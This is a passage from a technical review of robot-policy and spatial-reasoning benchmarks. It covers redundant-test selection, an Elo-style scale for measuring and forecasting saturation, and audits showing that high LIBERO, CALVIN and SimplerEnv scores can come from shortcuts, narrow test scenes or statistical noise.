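A regression can use only models with scores on every test involved, so the number of usable models falls from 51 at step 1 to 33 at step 4 and 27 from step 8 onward. The last step fits eleven predictors to 27 models. Even if the predictors were pure noise, R² would average 11/26, or about 0.42.

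RoboSpatial shows the effect most clearly. At step 9, the eight tests already chosen appear to explain 81.6% of its variance. In the audit's other analysis, which predicts each model without using its own score, eleven tests explain only 35.1%. Using that figure would raise RoboSpatial's U from 0.019 to 0.067. Redoing the last eight steps this way raises the total and lowers the first four tests' share from 78.5% to about 66%. This estimate is rough because it uses all eleven predictors for each test, but it suggests that dropping eight tests loses more than the audit reports.

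The 27 models are also not a fair sample. Seventeen have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and only two are among the top ten on the leaderboard Navasardyan and Davtyan built from their four chosen tests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found more overlap among weaker models, so the later steps probably overstate the redundancy for a developer choosing between strong models.

A developer with a matrix like this could also check whether the selection depends on which models were included. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of language models, used greedy selection on nine benchmarks and 16 models, then repeated it on 10,000 random redraws of the 16 models, allowing repeats. Its own measure was among the first three picks in 97% of the redraws. The audit doesn't include such a test for its four picks. Twelve tests also leave little need for a greedy search, since a computer could compare all 495 possible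 sets of four.

### What the cut saves

Cutting the suite from twelve tests to four removes only 9,576 of its 39,867 questions, or 24%, because the four chosen tests include the three longest. If a developer uses the common 1,050-question version of MindCube, the four tests still hold about half of the suite's questions, and VSI-Bench's questions take more compute to run because they come with video.

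The rule doesn't account for cost. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose five tests from only the cheap ones, the median prediction error rose only from 3.93 to 4.55 points. Developers could also remove questions within each test, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues did with item clustering. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that half the questions were enough to give nearly the same ranking on most of the 18 image tests they examined, but RealWorldQA needed nearly 80% of its questions to rank the strongest models reliably. Reproducing the scores themselves took over 90% of the questions on average.

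No test in the matrix measures whether a robot completes a task, as Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge. The rule finds tests that separate models in different ways, but it can't show which of those differences affect task completion. If one pointing test predicted grasping success and BLINK did not, the rule would still select BLINK over a second pointing test.

### When to keep a redundant test

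Near-duplicate benchmarks are most useful when a developer is choosing between a few strong models. In the October 2026 comparison from the ACE-Brain-0.6 developers, the rank correlation between Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench is 0.18 across the seven models tabulated in the grounding section. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ranks first on RefSpatial-Bench but fifth on Where2Place. Seven models are too few to show that the relationship has changed, and Where2Place is a short test. But a developer who dropped Where2Place because of the audit's 0.860 correlation would miss this disagreement.

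Short tests of the same ability can also be more useful when pooled. A Where2Place score near 42% has a margin of error of about ten points. Pooling its questions with the 200 in RefSpatial-Bench would cut the margin to less than six points. Including Where2Place adds only 100 questions to a suite, compared with 21,154 for MindCube.

A second test can also expose training aimed at the first one. If a model's VSI-Bench score jumps after training on similar questions but its score on another test of room layout does not, the gain may not extend beyond VSI-Bench. Two tests whose scores normally rise together are best for this, because a sudden gap between them is easy to notice. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that even when their method can predict a test's score, running the test is still useful because it can show where a model fails or whether it saw the test data in training.

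Some developers want a representative test more than a distinctive one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend that a developer who can afford only one test choose the one that overlaps most with the others, because its ranking of models is closest to theirs. The audit's rule tends to leave such tests until last. It chooses CV-Bench last, even though CV-Bench has the highest loading on the shared component, partly because most models already score well on it. It chooses ERQA second to last because the other tests predict its scores well, though a developer who could run only 400 questions might reasonably start with ERQA.

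A developer also needs a direct score for any narrow skill the robot depends on, such as finding free space on a crowded shelf, even if another test usually predicts that score. The developer can keep both tests without distorting the overall average by averaging their two scores first and counting the result once.

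## How saturation is defined, measured and forecast

A test stops being useful for choosing between strong models once they all pass it, even if it overlaps with no other test. A test that every model fails is just as uninformative, and new robot benchmarks are often nearly that hard at first. Developers therefore need to know where current models score within each benchmark's range and how long they will take to reach the top.

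### Why a benchmark works only over a limited range

Suppose one policy always has twice the odds of success of another, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On a task that the weaker policy completes half the time, the stronger one succeeds 67% of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference takes about 130 rollouts per policy. On an easier task, where the two might succeed 95.0% and 97.4% of the time, it takes about 960 per policy. On a very hard task, with success rates of 1% and 2%, it takes about 2,400.

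The same thing happens in real results. Yang and colleagues rated policies on several benchmarks, then recalculated the ratings from random samples of the data. On RoboDojo, 1% of the rollouts, or about 60 per policy, reproduced the final order almost exactly (a rank correlation of 0.95). LIBERO needed half of its rollouts, or about 950 per policy, because most LIBERO attempts succeed regardless of the policy. The comparison is rough because each rating also depends on the policy's results on other benchmarks.

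RoboDojo was far from saturated when Chen and colleagues launched it in July 2026 with 30 policies. The best average score was 21%, even with partial credit.

### One scale for policies and tasks

Yang and colleagues put policies and tasks on one scale to compare policies that never ran the same benchmark. Their 44 policies date from December 2022 to October 2026, and their 212 test cases come from LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo. A test case is a task under fixed conditions, so the clean and randomized versions of a RoboTwin task count separately. Of the 395,092 rollouts, 74% came from public leaderboards, and the team ran another 23%.

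Few policies have results on all four benchmarks, but 25 have results on at least two. These policies link the benchmarks, much as students who sat two different exams let an exam board compare the exams. The model behind the scale is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (μ + γ − β) / 173.7

P is the policy's expected score on a task, from 0 to 1. μ is its general capability. γ is its offset, which is how much better or worse it does on this benchmark than expected from its general capability. β is the difficulty of the task. The sum μ + γ is the policy's level on the benchmark. Dividing by 173.7 puts μ, γ and β in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A gain of 120 points doubles the odds of success, and a gain of 400 points multiplies them by ten.

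The best policy in the data is WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, a VLA from X Square Robot. Its general capability is 2078 and its offset on RoboDojo is 117, which puts its level there at 2195. RoboDojo's median task has a difficulty of 2250. The right-hand side is therefore (2195 − 2250) / 173.7 = −0.317, which gives odds of 0.73 to 1 and an expected score on that task of 0.73 / 1.73, or 42%. Without the offset, the expected score would be 27%.

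That 42% includes partial credit, so the policy would complete the task less than 42% of the time. Refitting the model on plain success or failure hardly changes the policies' ranking, and WALL-OSS-1.0-lite still comes first.

Offsets can be very large. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA from 2025, succeeds in 97% of LIBERO rollouts but almost never on RoboDojo. Its level is 657 points higher on LIBERO, and it ranks only 38th in general capability. If a policy has results on only one benchmark, the data can't separate its general capability from its offset. In that case, the statistical model attributes 82% of the policy's distance from the average to general capability, a share that follows from the researchers' starting assumptions. WALL-OSS-1.0-lite ran only RoboDojo, so its 117-point offset comes from this rule.

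Ratings are less precise for policies that score near zero. GPT-5.5 succeeded in fewer than 1% of its RoboDojo rollouts, and the 95% interval for its rating is 334 points wide, compared with a median of 88 for all policies.

### How far to trust the scale

The researchers tested the scale by hiding all of a policy's results on one benchmark and predicting them from its other results. Over 61 such cases, the predicted average score was off by 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 points when they used the other policies' average on the same tasks as the prediction. The scale put two hidden policies in the right order 71% to 85% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A simpler model that used only benchmark averages did about as well, with an error of 6.4 points, but it doesn't estimate each task's difficulty, which the researchers need to measure saturation.

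The links between one-arm and two-arm benchmarks are weak. Predicting RoboTwin 2.0 scores from LIBERO results alone gave an error of 12.9 points, worse than the 10.1 points from using the other policies' average. So a comparison between a policy with results only on LIBERO and one with results only on RoboDojo is much less certain than it appears from their ratings.

One reason is that the "same" policy usually has different weights on each benchmark. Developers fine-tune a model separately for LIBERO and for RoboDojo, and Yang and colleagues count the versions as one policy if they come from the same model family. Without this assumption, few policies could link the benchmarks, but it sometimes fails badly. Based on OpenVLA-OFT's results on other benchmarks, the scale predicted a LIBERO score of 58.3, and the actual score was 97.2.

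Comparing difficulty between benchmarks also relies on an assumption that no data can confirm. If policies score lower on RoboDojo than on LIBERO, RoboDojo's tasks may be harder or the policies may be less well prepared for them. The researchers assumed that the offsets of a reference panel of seven open policies, including π0 and π0.5, average zero on every benchmark. Only two of these policies have SimplerEnv results, so the researchers used a different group of eight there.

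On this scale, RoboDojo's median task is about 1,200 times as difficult as LIBERO's, meaning a policy's odds of success are about 1/1,200 as high. If the panel were actually 200 points better prepared for LIBERO than for RoboDojo, the factor would be less than 400. But the choice of panel doesn't affect which benchmarks count as saturated, because it shifts a policy's level and the tasks' difficulty by the same amount.

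### The 50% rule and how long benchmarks last

Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated once its strongest policy has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of the tasks. By this definition, all the benchmarks except RoboDojo are saturated.

| Benchmark | Released | Median difficulty | Months until saturated | Tasks on which the best policy expects at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | 1024 | 12 at most | 100% |
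| SimplerEnv, Google robot | May 2024 | 1471 (both parts) | 7 | 100% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | May 2024 | 1471 (both parts) | 21 | 100% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean | June 2025 | 1524 | 0 | 100% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized | June 2025 | 1932 | 16 | 96% |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | 2250 | Not yet | 44% |

Benchmarks that were hard at release therefore lasted 7 to 21 months. RoboTwin 2.0's clean tasks were never hard by this standard, because π0.5, released two months earlier, could already saturate them. The lifetimes are approximate because the researchers use each policy's release date rather than its test date, and because a policy outside their sample of 44 could have saturated a benchmark sooner. For LIBERO, 12 months is an upper limit because the first policy tested on it in their data came out a year after the benchmark.

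The 50% threshold is lenient, especially because it counts partial credit, and it is a poor guide to whether a benchmark still separates strong policies. RoboTwin 2.0's randomized tasks are saturated by this rule, but the best average success rate on them is only 75.5%, which *PrismWAM* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports for a scaled-up version of its WAM. The next best policy, GigaBrain-0.7, scores 67.9%, the standard PrismWAM 53.2% and π0.5 46.0%. With the usual 100 rollouts on each of 50 tasks, the margin of error on each score is about 1.3 points, so the benchmark still separates these policies easily.

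On LIBERO, by contrast, the best policies score too close together to separate. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists three methods that average more than 99%. A stricter rule from Yang and colleagues requires an expected score of at least 90% on 90% of the tasks. Only LIBERO meets it, and it took 21 months to do so.

Under the model, moving from 50% to 90% on the same task takes 382 points. The best policies would need about six months to gain that at their recent pace, but more than three years at their average pace since 2022.

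Benchmarks also have plenty of room for improvement at an 80% success threshold. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time, on five benchmarks that the company has tracked since January 2025. The share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. Playground has a commercial interest in the subject because it evaluates models for developers, but its stricter measure also shows progress speeding up in the second half of 2026, as Yang and colleagues found.

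Saturation also depends on who is using the test. SmolVLA, a small VLA, scores only 67.4% on LIBERO, so its developers could still use the benchmark to measure improvements. A benchmark can have other faults long before it saturates, such as the shortcuts and statistical noise that Jiang and colleagues audit.

### Why the best RoboTwin 2.0 score is 76% or 96%

The best score on RoboTwin 2.0's randomized scenes is 76% in the analysis by Yang and colleagues and 96% in the paper by Wang and colleagues, but the policies were trained on different data. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the official leaderboard requires developers to train on 50 demonstrations per task, all from clean scenes, and to report clean and randomized success rates separately. Other papers use a "full-data" protocol that adds 500 randomized demonstrations per task, which raises the total from 2,500 demonstrations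 to 27,500.

The table shows success rates in randomized scenes under each protocol. The full-data scores for Fast-WAM, ABot-M0 and π0.5 come from *Riemann-1.0* (2026), and the other scores come from Wang and colleagues.

| Policy | Clean demonstrations only | Clean and randomized demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| PatchWAM | 66.7% | 96.2% |
| π0.5 | 46.0% | 76.8% |
| ABot-M0 | 30.4% | 85.1% |
| X-WAM | 25.8% | 90.7% |
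| Fast-WAM | 1.9% | 91.8% |

The training protocol changes the ranking of the policies as well as their scores. Fast-WAM ranks last and π0.5 second when the policies train only on clean scenes, but they swap places when the policies train on both kinds of scene. *CSWAM* (2026) describes the full-data result as a measure of mixed training, not of transfer. The clean-only score is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how a policy performs on a cluttered table it was not trained on, and the full-data score is more relevant if the developer can reproduce the robot's working conditions during training.

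The full-data protocol also saturates sooner. LingBot-VA, a WAM from January 2026, averages 91.6% on randomized scenes under it, so those tasks were probably saturated about seven months after release instead of 16. The top two averages over clean and randomized scenes, 96.12% for PatchWAM and 95.94% for MotuBrain, are too close to rank the two models.

Training data can differ within one protocol. PatchWAM's full-data result includes 2,100 extra augmented demonstrations for seven tasks with low success rates. Its clean-only result comes from training on clean images with altered appearance, which may have helped with randomized scenes. Some papers also lead with the average of the clean and randomized scores. For the scaled-up PrismWAM, that average is 83.7%, which is 8 points above its randomized score.

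Test settings also affect scores. On SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks, Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 54.2% for GR00T N1.5, another team measured 61.9%, and NVIDIA, which developed the model, reported 67.8%. On LIBERO, π0 succeeded 71.2% of the time when it replanned after every five actions and 65.9% when it carried out all 50 planned actions before replanning. Developers should therefore compare saturation dates only when the scores share a training protocol and, where possible, test settings.

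### Which tasks stay hard

RoboDojo's eight Open tasks, whose goals are open-ended or depend on language or images, make up 15% of its 54 test cases. They are the hardest group on the common scale, with a median difficulty of 2782, and seven of them are rated harder than the best policy's level. RoboDojo therefore can't saturate until one policy reaches an expected score of 50% on at least two of those seven, even if it reaches that score on every other test case.

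Tasks that test memory, precision and generalization are mostly close to the best policy's level, and six of the eight long-horizon tasks are below it, so these categories are less of an obstacle to saturation than the Open tasks. The order may be different for LLM agents, which do better on Open tasks than the scale predicts. The model gives each task a single difficulty for all policies, so it can't represent a group of systems that finds different tasks hard.

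Randomizing the scene made the task harder in all 69 cases where the researchers had both a clean and a randomized version. It lowered an expected score of 50% to 19% on RoboDojo and to 39% on SimplerEnv. The effect varies greatly between policies. On RoboTwin 2.0, GigaBrain-0.7 scores 66.8% in clean scenes and 67.9% in randomized ones after training only on clean demonstrations, while Fast-WAM drops from 77.8% to 1.9%. A policy's score in clean scenes is therefore a poor guide to how it will do when the scene changes.

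### Growth rates and the forecast for RoboDojo

General capability rose by an average of 171 Elo points a year between December 2022 and October 2026, so the odds of success doubled every 8.5 months. The best policy's rating rose much less steadily, by about 70 points a year until Galaxea released G0.5 in June 2026 and by about 730 points a year after that. Raw scores also began rising faster. The best result on RoboTwin 2.0's randomized scenes stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. The best score on RoboDojo rose from 21% to 42% within four months.

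The contrast may be exaggerated because the early trend starts with Google's RT-1, from 2022, whose rating may be too high. RT-1 has results only on SimplerEnv, part of which simulates Google's own robot, and it ranks nine places above π0, which came out almost two years later. If RT-1 is overrated, the best policies improved faster before June 2026 than the scale shows.

To forecast when RoboDojo will saturate, Yang and colleagues assume that the best policy will keep improving as fast as it has since June 2026. Ninety percent of RoboDojo's tasks have a difficulty of 2758 or less, which is 680 points above the general capability of WALL-OSS-1.0-lite. At 727 points a year, a policy would gain those points in about 11 months, by September 2027. The 95% interval runs from April 2027 to January 2028. It accounts for uncertainty about the tasks and policies in the sample, but not for the possibility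 that progress slows down.

Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Pace assumed | Elo points per year | RoboDojo saturates |
|---|---|---|
| Best level on RoboDojo since its release | 877 | June 2027 |
| Best general capability since June 2026 | 727 | September 2027 |
| Best general capability over the last six months | 555 | February 2028 |
| Best general capability over the last twelve months | 316 | January 2029 |
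| Best level on randomized RoboTwin 2.0 in its first 16 months | About 200 | 2029 |
| Straight line through all record-setting policies since 2022 | 117 | About 2033 |

The 2033 date comes from extending Yang and colleagues' fitted line, which reaches RoboDojo's median task in March 2029. They call their extrapolations naive, and the main forecast uses only eight records set within about four months. But forecasts based on older trends have been too low. A straight line fitted to policies released before mid-2025 underestimates the 28 later policies by an average of 140 points.

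The forecast doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, whose score of 65% on RoboDojo suggests an earlier date. A rough interpolation between the published task difficulties puts a 65% average at a level of about 2450. If progress continued from there at the pace since June, RoboDojo would saturate in spring 2027. This assumes that Fable 5.2's strengths are spread across the tasks like a typical policy's, which may be wrong for an LLM agent. Fable 5.2 could average 65% while still failing on enough tasks to keep the benchmark unsaturated.

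In its own index, which includes language models, Playground also found that the odds of the leading policy outscoring π0 on the same benchmark doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. These odds compare two policies, whereas Yang and colleagues compare a policy with a task, so the doubling times aren't directly comparable.

The two analyses disagree about robot policies. Playground finds that dedicated robot models are still on the slower two-year trend and that most of the recent jump came from language models, mainly Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In the other analysis, trained VLAs and WAMs set seven of the eight records since June 2026. If Playground is right, RoboDojo will stay useful longer for developers who compare only trained policies.

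The median difficulty of new benchmarks has risen by about 370 points a year, half as fast as the best policy has improved since June. Yang and colleagues estimate that a benchmark released in September 2027 would need tasks ranging in difficulty from about 2760 to 3480 to last a year. A benchmark that followed the earlier trend in difficulty would last about eight months, because the best policy would score about 56% on its median task at release.

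## What high scores on the most-used manipulation benchmarks do not show

Researchers keep reporting LIBERO results even though the benchmark no longer separates the best policies. By 21 May 2026, Jiang and colleagues had found 551 papers with LIBERO results, including 79 from March 2026. The true count is probably higher, because their search left out several indexes, including Google Scholar. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) call LIBERO the field's "common currency" in *LIBERO-PRO*. Once most rival methods have a LIBERO score, a new method needs one too, whatever its developers think of the test.

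Jiang and colleagues ran four checks on LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 to examine what a high score shows. The most frequently reported benchmarks failed the most checks.

### A policy that cannot read

The researchers built a deliberately small policy, which they call a probe. It has about 90 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA, a well-known VLA from 2024. A pretrained image encoder processes the camera views, and a small network turns the result into movements. The probe does not process language. Each LIBERO suite has ten fixed instructions, so the probe receives a code for the task instead of the text and learns during training what each code means. It could not follow an eleventh instruction, because it would have no code for it.

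| Benchmark | Probe | A well-known VLA | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% (OpenVLA) | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 88.4% (OpenVLA) | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% (OpenVLA) | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 53.7% (OpenVLA) | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, unseen desk | 3.24 of 5 | 2.48 (RoboFlamingo) | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized, full data | 59.4% | 72.8% (X-VLA) | 96.1% |
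| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% (GR00T N1) | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 0.0% | 95.8% (X-VLA) | 97.9% |

On three of the four LIBERO suites, the probe scores within a point of the best published result. A high LIBERO score is therefore not evidence that a policy understands instructions or benefited from large-scale robot pretraining. It isn't evidence against either, because a policy with those advantages would also score well.

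The probe's LIBERO scores are somewhat inflated because LIBERO has no separate validation set, and the researchers kept whichever saved version did best on the test itself. The last version from each training run scored 98.2%, 99.4%, 94.8% and 88.0%, still far above OpenVLA.

A much larger model doesn't necessarily do better. For *RoboSeed* (2026), Ma, Chen and colleagues trained ABot-M0, a VLA that contains a 4-billion-parameter VLM. ABot-M0 scored 97.4%, 100%, 97.6% and 92.0% on the same four suites, almost the same as the probe. On CALVIN, with all four desks in the training data, it completed an average of 3.63 out of five tasks, compared with 3.87 for the probe.

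The probe's low scores on other benchmarks do not show that they test language. On RoboCasa, the researchers trained a separate model for each of the 24 tasks, so the probe did not need instructions there either. It failed because the kitchen scenes vary much more than LIBERO's tabletop scenes. On SimplerEnv, where the training instructions are not a short fixed list, the researchers gave the probe a text encoder, and it still scored zero.

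Allada, Bhatia and colleagues describe a further weakness of LIBERO-Object in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*. The task files allow the target object to start anywhere in a five-by-five-centimetre square. In the 50 starting scenes supplied with each task, however, its position varies by less than two centimetres, and in six of the ten tasks it is the same in every scene.

The researchers wrote a controller that ignores the cameras and reaches for the target's average position. It picked up a can of alphabet soup in 25 of 30 rollouts, but in only 10 when they spread the can's starting positions over the full square. The same controller succeeded in all 30 when they gave it the can's true position, so the new scenes were not too hard for the arm. This experiment covers one task, and it doesn't show that trained policies also reach for an average position.

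### Whether 492 successes beat 488

A LIBERO suite has 500 standard rollouts, 50 for each of ten tasks. Suppose the previous record is 488 successes (97.6%) and a new policy gets 492 (98.4%). If both policies faced the same 500 starting scenes, only the scenes where their results differ can show which one is better. Let w be the number of scenes that only the new policy passed and l the number that only the old one passed. Apart from a small correction for differences between tasks, the test used by Jiang and colleagues is

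Z = (w − l) / √(w + l)

The gain is significant at the 5% level if Z is above 1.64. In this example w − l is always 4, but w + l could be anything from 4 to 20.

| Only the new policy passed | Only the old policy passed | Z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 1.63 | Borderline |
| 6 | 2 | 1.41 | No |
| 12 | 8 | 0.89 | No |

Most papers publish only the totals, which are consistent with every row of the table. Jiang and colleagues therefore derived limits on what totals alone can prove. If the record is 488 successes, a new policy needs at least 491 for the gain to possibly be significant, and 495 for the totals alone to prove that it is. If the record is 498 or more, even a perfect score can't be a significant improvement. The best reported score on LIBERO-Spatial, 99.8%, is already above that threshold.

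The test also finds significance too easily when the policies differ on only a few scenes. If two equally good policies differed on four scenes, the new one would win all four by chance one time in 16 (about 6%). An exact test would therefore not count even the first row as a significant improvement.

The researchers applied these limits to published claims of a new best result. The totals are enough to establish a significant gain for only 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. For most of the remaining LIBERO claims, nobody can tell whether the gain is significant without the result of each rollout. The shares are higher on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 partly because fewer papers report results on them, which leaves larger gaps between records.

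Running the same policy from the same starting scenes on a computer with a different processor can also change the results. When the researchers did this, tiny numerical differences appeared in the simulation of all ten LIBERO tasks they traced. In five tasks, the differences grew until they changed the camera images and the robot's actions. In one rollout, they changed the images at step 54, the actions at step 58 and the recorded outcome at step 88. A gain of one or two successes in 500 can therefore come from a change in hardware.

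### Tests that cover a narrow slice of the training data

In CALVIN's most common version, a policy trains on three simulated desks and is tested on a fourth. The coloured blocks can start anywhere within a range during training, but in the test they always start in the same places. Jiang and colleagues picked new starting positions for the test from the training range and kept everything else the same.

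| Policy | Tasks completed, fixed blocks | Tasks completed, moved blocks | Share lost | All five tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 25% | 70.9% → 45.9% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 23% | 43.1% → 29.6% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 21% | 20.9% → 14.5% |

All three policies did worse even though they could have seen every block position in training, so their original scores overstate how well they handle the desk. The researchers note that later policies lose more and link this to methods gradually becoming tuned to the benchmark. The evidence for that trend is weak, because the three policies lose nearly the same proportion of their original scores and their ranking doesn't change.

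The researchers changed SimplerEnv's block-stacking task in three ways: reversing the colours in the instruction, raising the blocks onto supports, and randomizing the block positions and the arm's starting pose. All three changes also occur in the real-robot recordings that policies usually train on. The researchers tested four policies on each change, and scores clearly fell in six of the 12 cases. X-VLA's score fell the most, from 59.7% to 31.3% with raised blocks, possibly because it had learned to assume that every block sits on the table. The 288 rollouts behind each original score repeat the same 24 starting scenes 12 times, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

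Policies don't seem to have memorized the exact test scenes, though. Three strong policies' scores changed by less than one percentage point on new LIBERO starting positions drawn from the same narrow range, with 10,000 rollouts per policy. Two new sets of CALVIN instruction chains changed the average by at most 0.11 tasks. A team that only redraws the test scenes will therefore miss the problem that the scenes vary so little.

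### Training data recorded beside the test

Li and colleagues built SimplerEnv for policies trained on real-robot data, but its rules don't restrict the training data, so a developer can record demonstrations in the simulator itself. X-VLA, a 900-million-parameter model trained on a broad mix of real and simulated data, had a reported 92 successes in 96 WidowX trials. Jiang and colleagues trained four 22-million-parameter policies, one for each task, which together succeeded in 91.

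Each small policy learned from 120 scripted demonstrations, five for each of the task's 24 official starting positions. The script shifted objects by at most 2.5 millimetres along each axis and rotated them by up to 15 degrees. The 90-million-parameter probe has a similar design but was trained on real recordings, and it scored zero on the same tasks. For small policies like these, the source of the training data seems to matter much more than the number of parameters.

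The researchers adjusted the script until the small policies did well, so 91 out of 96 shows only that such a score is possible and does not suggest that X-VLA used the same method. But two policies with nearly the same SimplerEnv score can differ greatly in how well they would handle a new kitchen, and a developer has to read the training section of each paper to find out.

### Four harder versions of LIBERO

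Other teams have built perturbed benchmarks, which are versions of an existing benchmark with controlled changes to things like objects, cameras or wording. At least four of them are based on LIBERO.

| Benchmark | What it changes | Policies tested | Standard LIBERO | After the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | Objects, positions, wording, goals, surroundings | 3 | Above 90% | Down to 0% for some changes |
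| LIBERO-Plus | Seven factors, 10,030 variants | 10 | 76.5–97.6% | 15.6–69.6% |
| LIBERO-X | New tasks and training data, five levels of difficulty | 5 | Not directly comparable | Average 39.4% at level 1, 8.2% at level 5 |
| LIBERO-MOR | 22 disturbances at three strengths | 7 | 79.0–97.0% | 39.7–62.7% |

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO. The policies failed most often when the researchers moved objects or changed the goal. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of rollouts with moved objects, while the other two scored zero. The policies also continued as usual when the instruction was a string of random letters. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm reached for the bottle's usual place.

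Some of the zeros came from a fault in the benchmark. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster and Better?* that LIBERO-PRO's software took the instruction from an old file name instead of the updated task. A policy could be told to turn on the stove in a task that required the stove to be off. After they corrected the instructions, π0.5's success rate on tasks with changed goals rose from 0.4% to 53.2% on LIBERO-Spatial, from 8.6% to 20.0% on LIBERO-Goal and from 0% to 10.6% on LIBERO-Object. Scores with moved objects rose by at most five points, and after the correction they ranged from 19% to 51%. The weakness with moved objects is therefore real, but the original results probably exaggerated how badly policies respond to a new goal.

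*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, wording, lighting, background and image noise. Policies did much better with new backgrounds than with a moved camera or a different starting pose. π0's score fell from 94.2% on unchanged scenes to 13.8% with new camera positions and 6.0% with new starting poses. The paper calls such changes modest, but some of them double the camera's distance or move it far around the scene. A version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera scored 56.4% on the camera changes, while a version without one scored 10.4%.

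The researchers also gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions. Its score stayed almost the same on LIBERO-Object and dropped sharply only on LIBERO-Long. When they asked policies for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original one. Rewording an instruction is therefore a weak test of whether a policy understands it, since a policy that ignores language will pass.

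Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the training data as well as the tests in *LIBERO-X*. Their training set has 2,520 human demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, so each scene supports about six tasks and a policy can't infer the goal from the scene alone. The tests have five levels, each adding a difficulty to the ones before it. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded 65.2% of the time at level 1, where objects are moved slightly, 53.2% at level 2, where they are moved further, 36.0% at level 3, where the scene is also rearranged, 24.1% at level 4, where the objects also look different, and 18.0% at level 5, where the instruction is also reworded.

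Even level 1, where the movements are small, is much harder than standard LIBERO, partly because the training set has only about four demonstrations per task and the time limit is 1.1 times what a person needs. Success kept rising until the limit reached about 1.3 times. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data scored 0.9% at level 1, compared with 29.0% for one trained on LIBERO-X data. The researchers conclude that varied movements matter more than the amount of data, but the comparison can't establish this because the second policy had the advantage of training on the same kind of task as the test.

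*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests policies under faults that a working robot might meet, such as motion blur, a partly blocked camera, errors in the measured arm position, late or lost commands, and misleading text in the instruction. Each policy ran 13,200 disturbed rollouts, each paired with an undisturbed one, and the disturbances changed the policies' ranking. AVA-VLA and CogACT scored 95.0% and 94.0% without disturbances, and 49.7% and 58.3% with them. A blocked camera reduced success the most, to an average of 33% of the policies' normal rates. With misleading text, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success rate, while several other policies kept more than 60%.

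Ten of LIBERO-MOR's 22 disturbances are visual, so its overall average depends heavily on vision. The benchmark also stops each rollout after 220 steps, compared with 600 in the original LIBERO paper, so a disturbance that only slows the arm can turn a success into a failure. When an instruction is vague or misleading, the benchmark still requires the original task, so a policy that recognizes the scene and ignores the text could do better on those items than one that reads it.

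### Memorization or weak generalization

Zhou and colleagues interpret the collapse in scores on LIBERO-PRO as proof that policies memorize their training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus put policies in situations their training never covered, so a drop may show only that a policy generalizes poorly. If every demonstration shows a table from the same camera position, a policy can learn everything the demonstrations offer and still fail when the camera moves. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues kept their own changes to CALVIN and SimplerEnv within what the training data covered.

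The reply is strongest for cameras and starting poses, where the change is far from anything in the LIBERO demonstrations. It is weaker for the swapped target, because LIBERO-Object has one training task for the alphabet soup and another for the tomato sauce, so the policy has seen both objects and both instructions. Fetching the soup when asked for the sauce suggests that the policy chose its action from the scene and not from the words. But the policy had not seen that scene paired with that request, which was also true in Tien-Smith and colleagues' tests with cups.

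The distinction matters to a developer who wants to fix the policy. Varied camera positions in the training data can solve a viewpoint problem, but a policy that ignores instructions needs scenes in which several tasks are possible, as in LIBERO-X. The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to deploy the policy. If their robot's camera may get moved by accident, a low score on moved cameras is a warning under either explanation.

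### How far newer models have closed the gap

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen a lot since Fei and colleagues tested the first ten policies. The table shows success rates by factor. The first three policies in the table trained only on standard LIBERO demonstrations, and the last also trained on more than 20,000 perturbed ones.

| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT, extra training |
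|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 65.7 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9 | 60.8 | 73.6 | 30.3 |
| Wording | 79.5 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 94.9 |
| Background | 93.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
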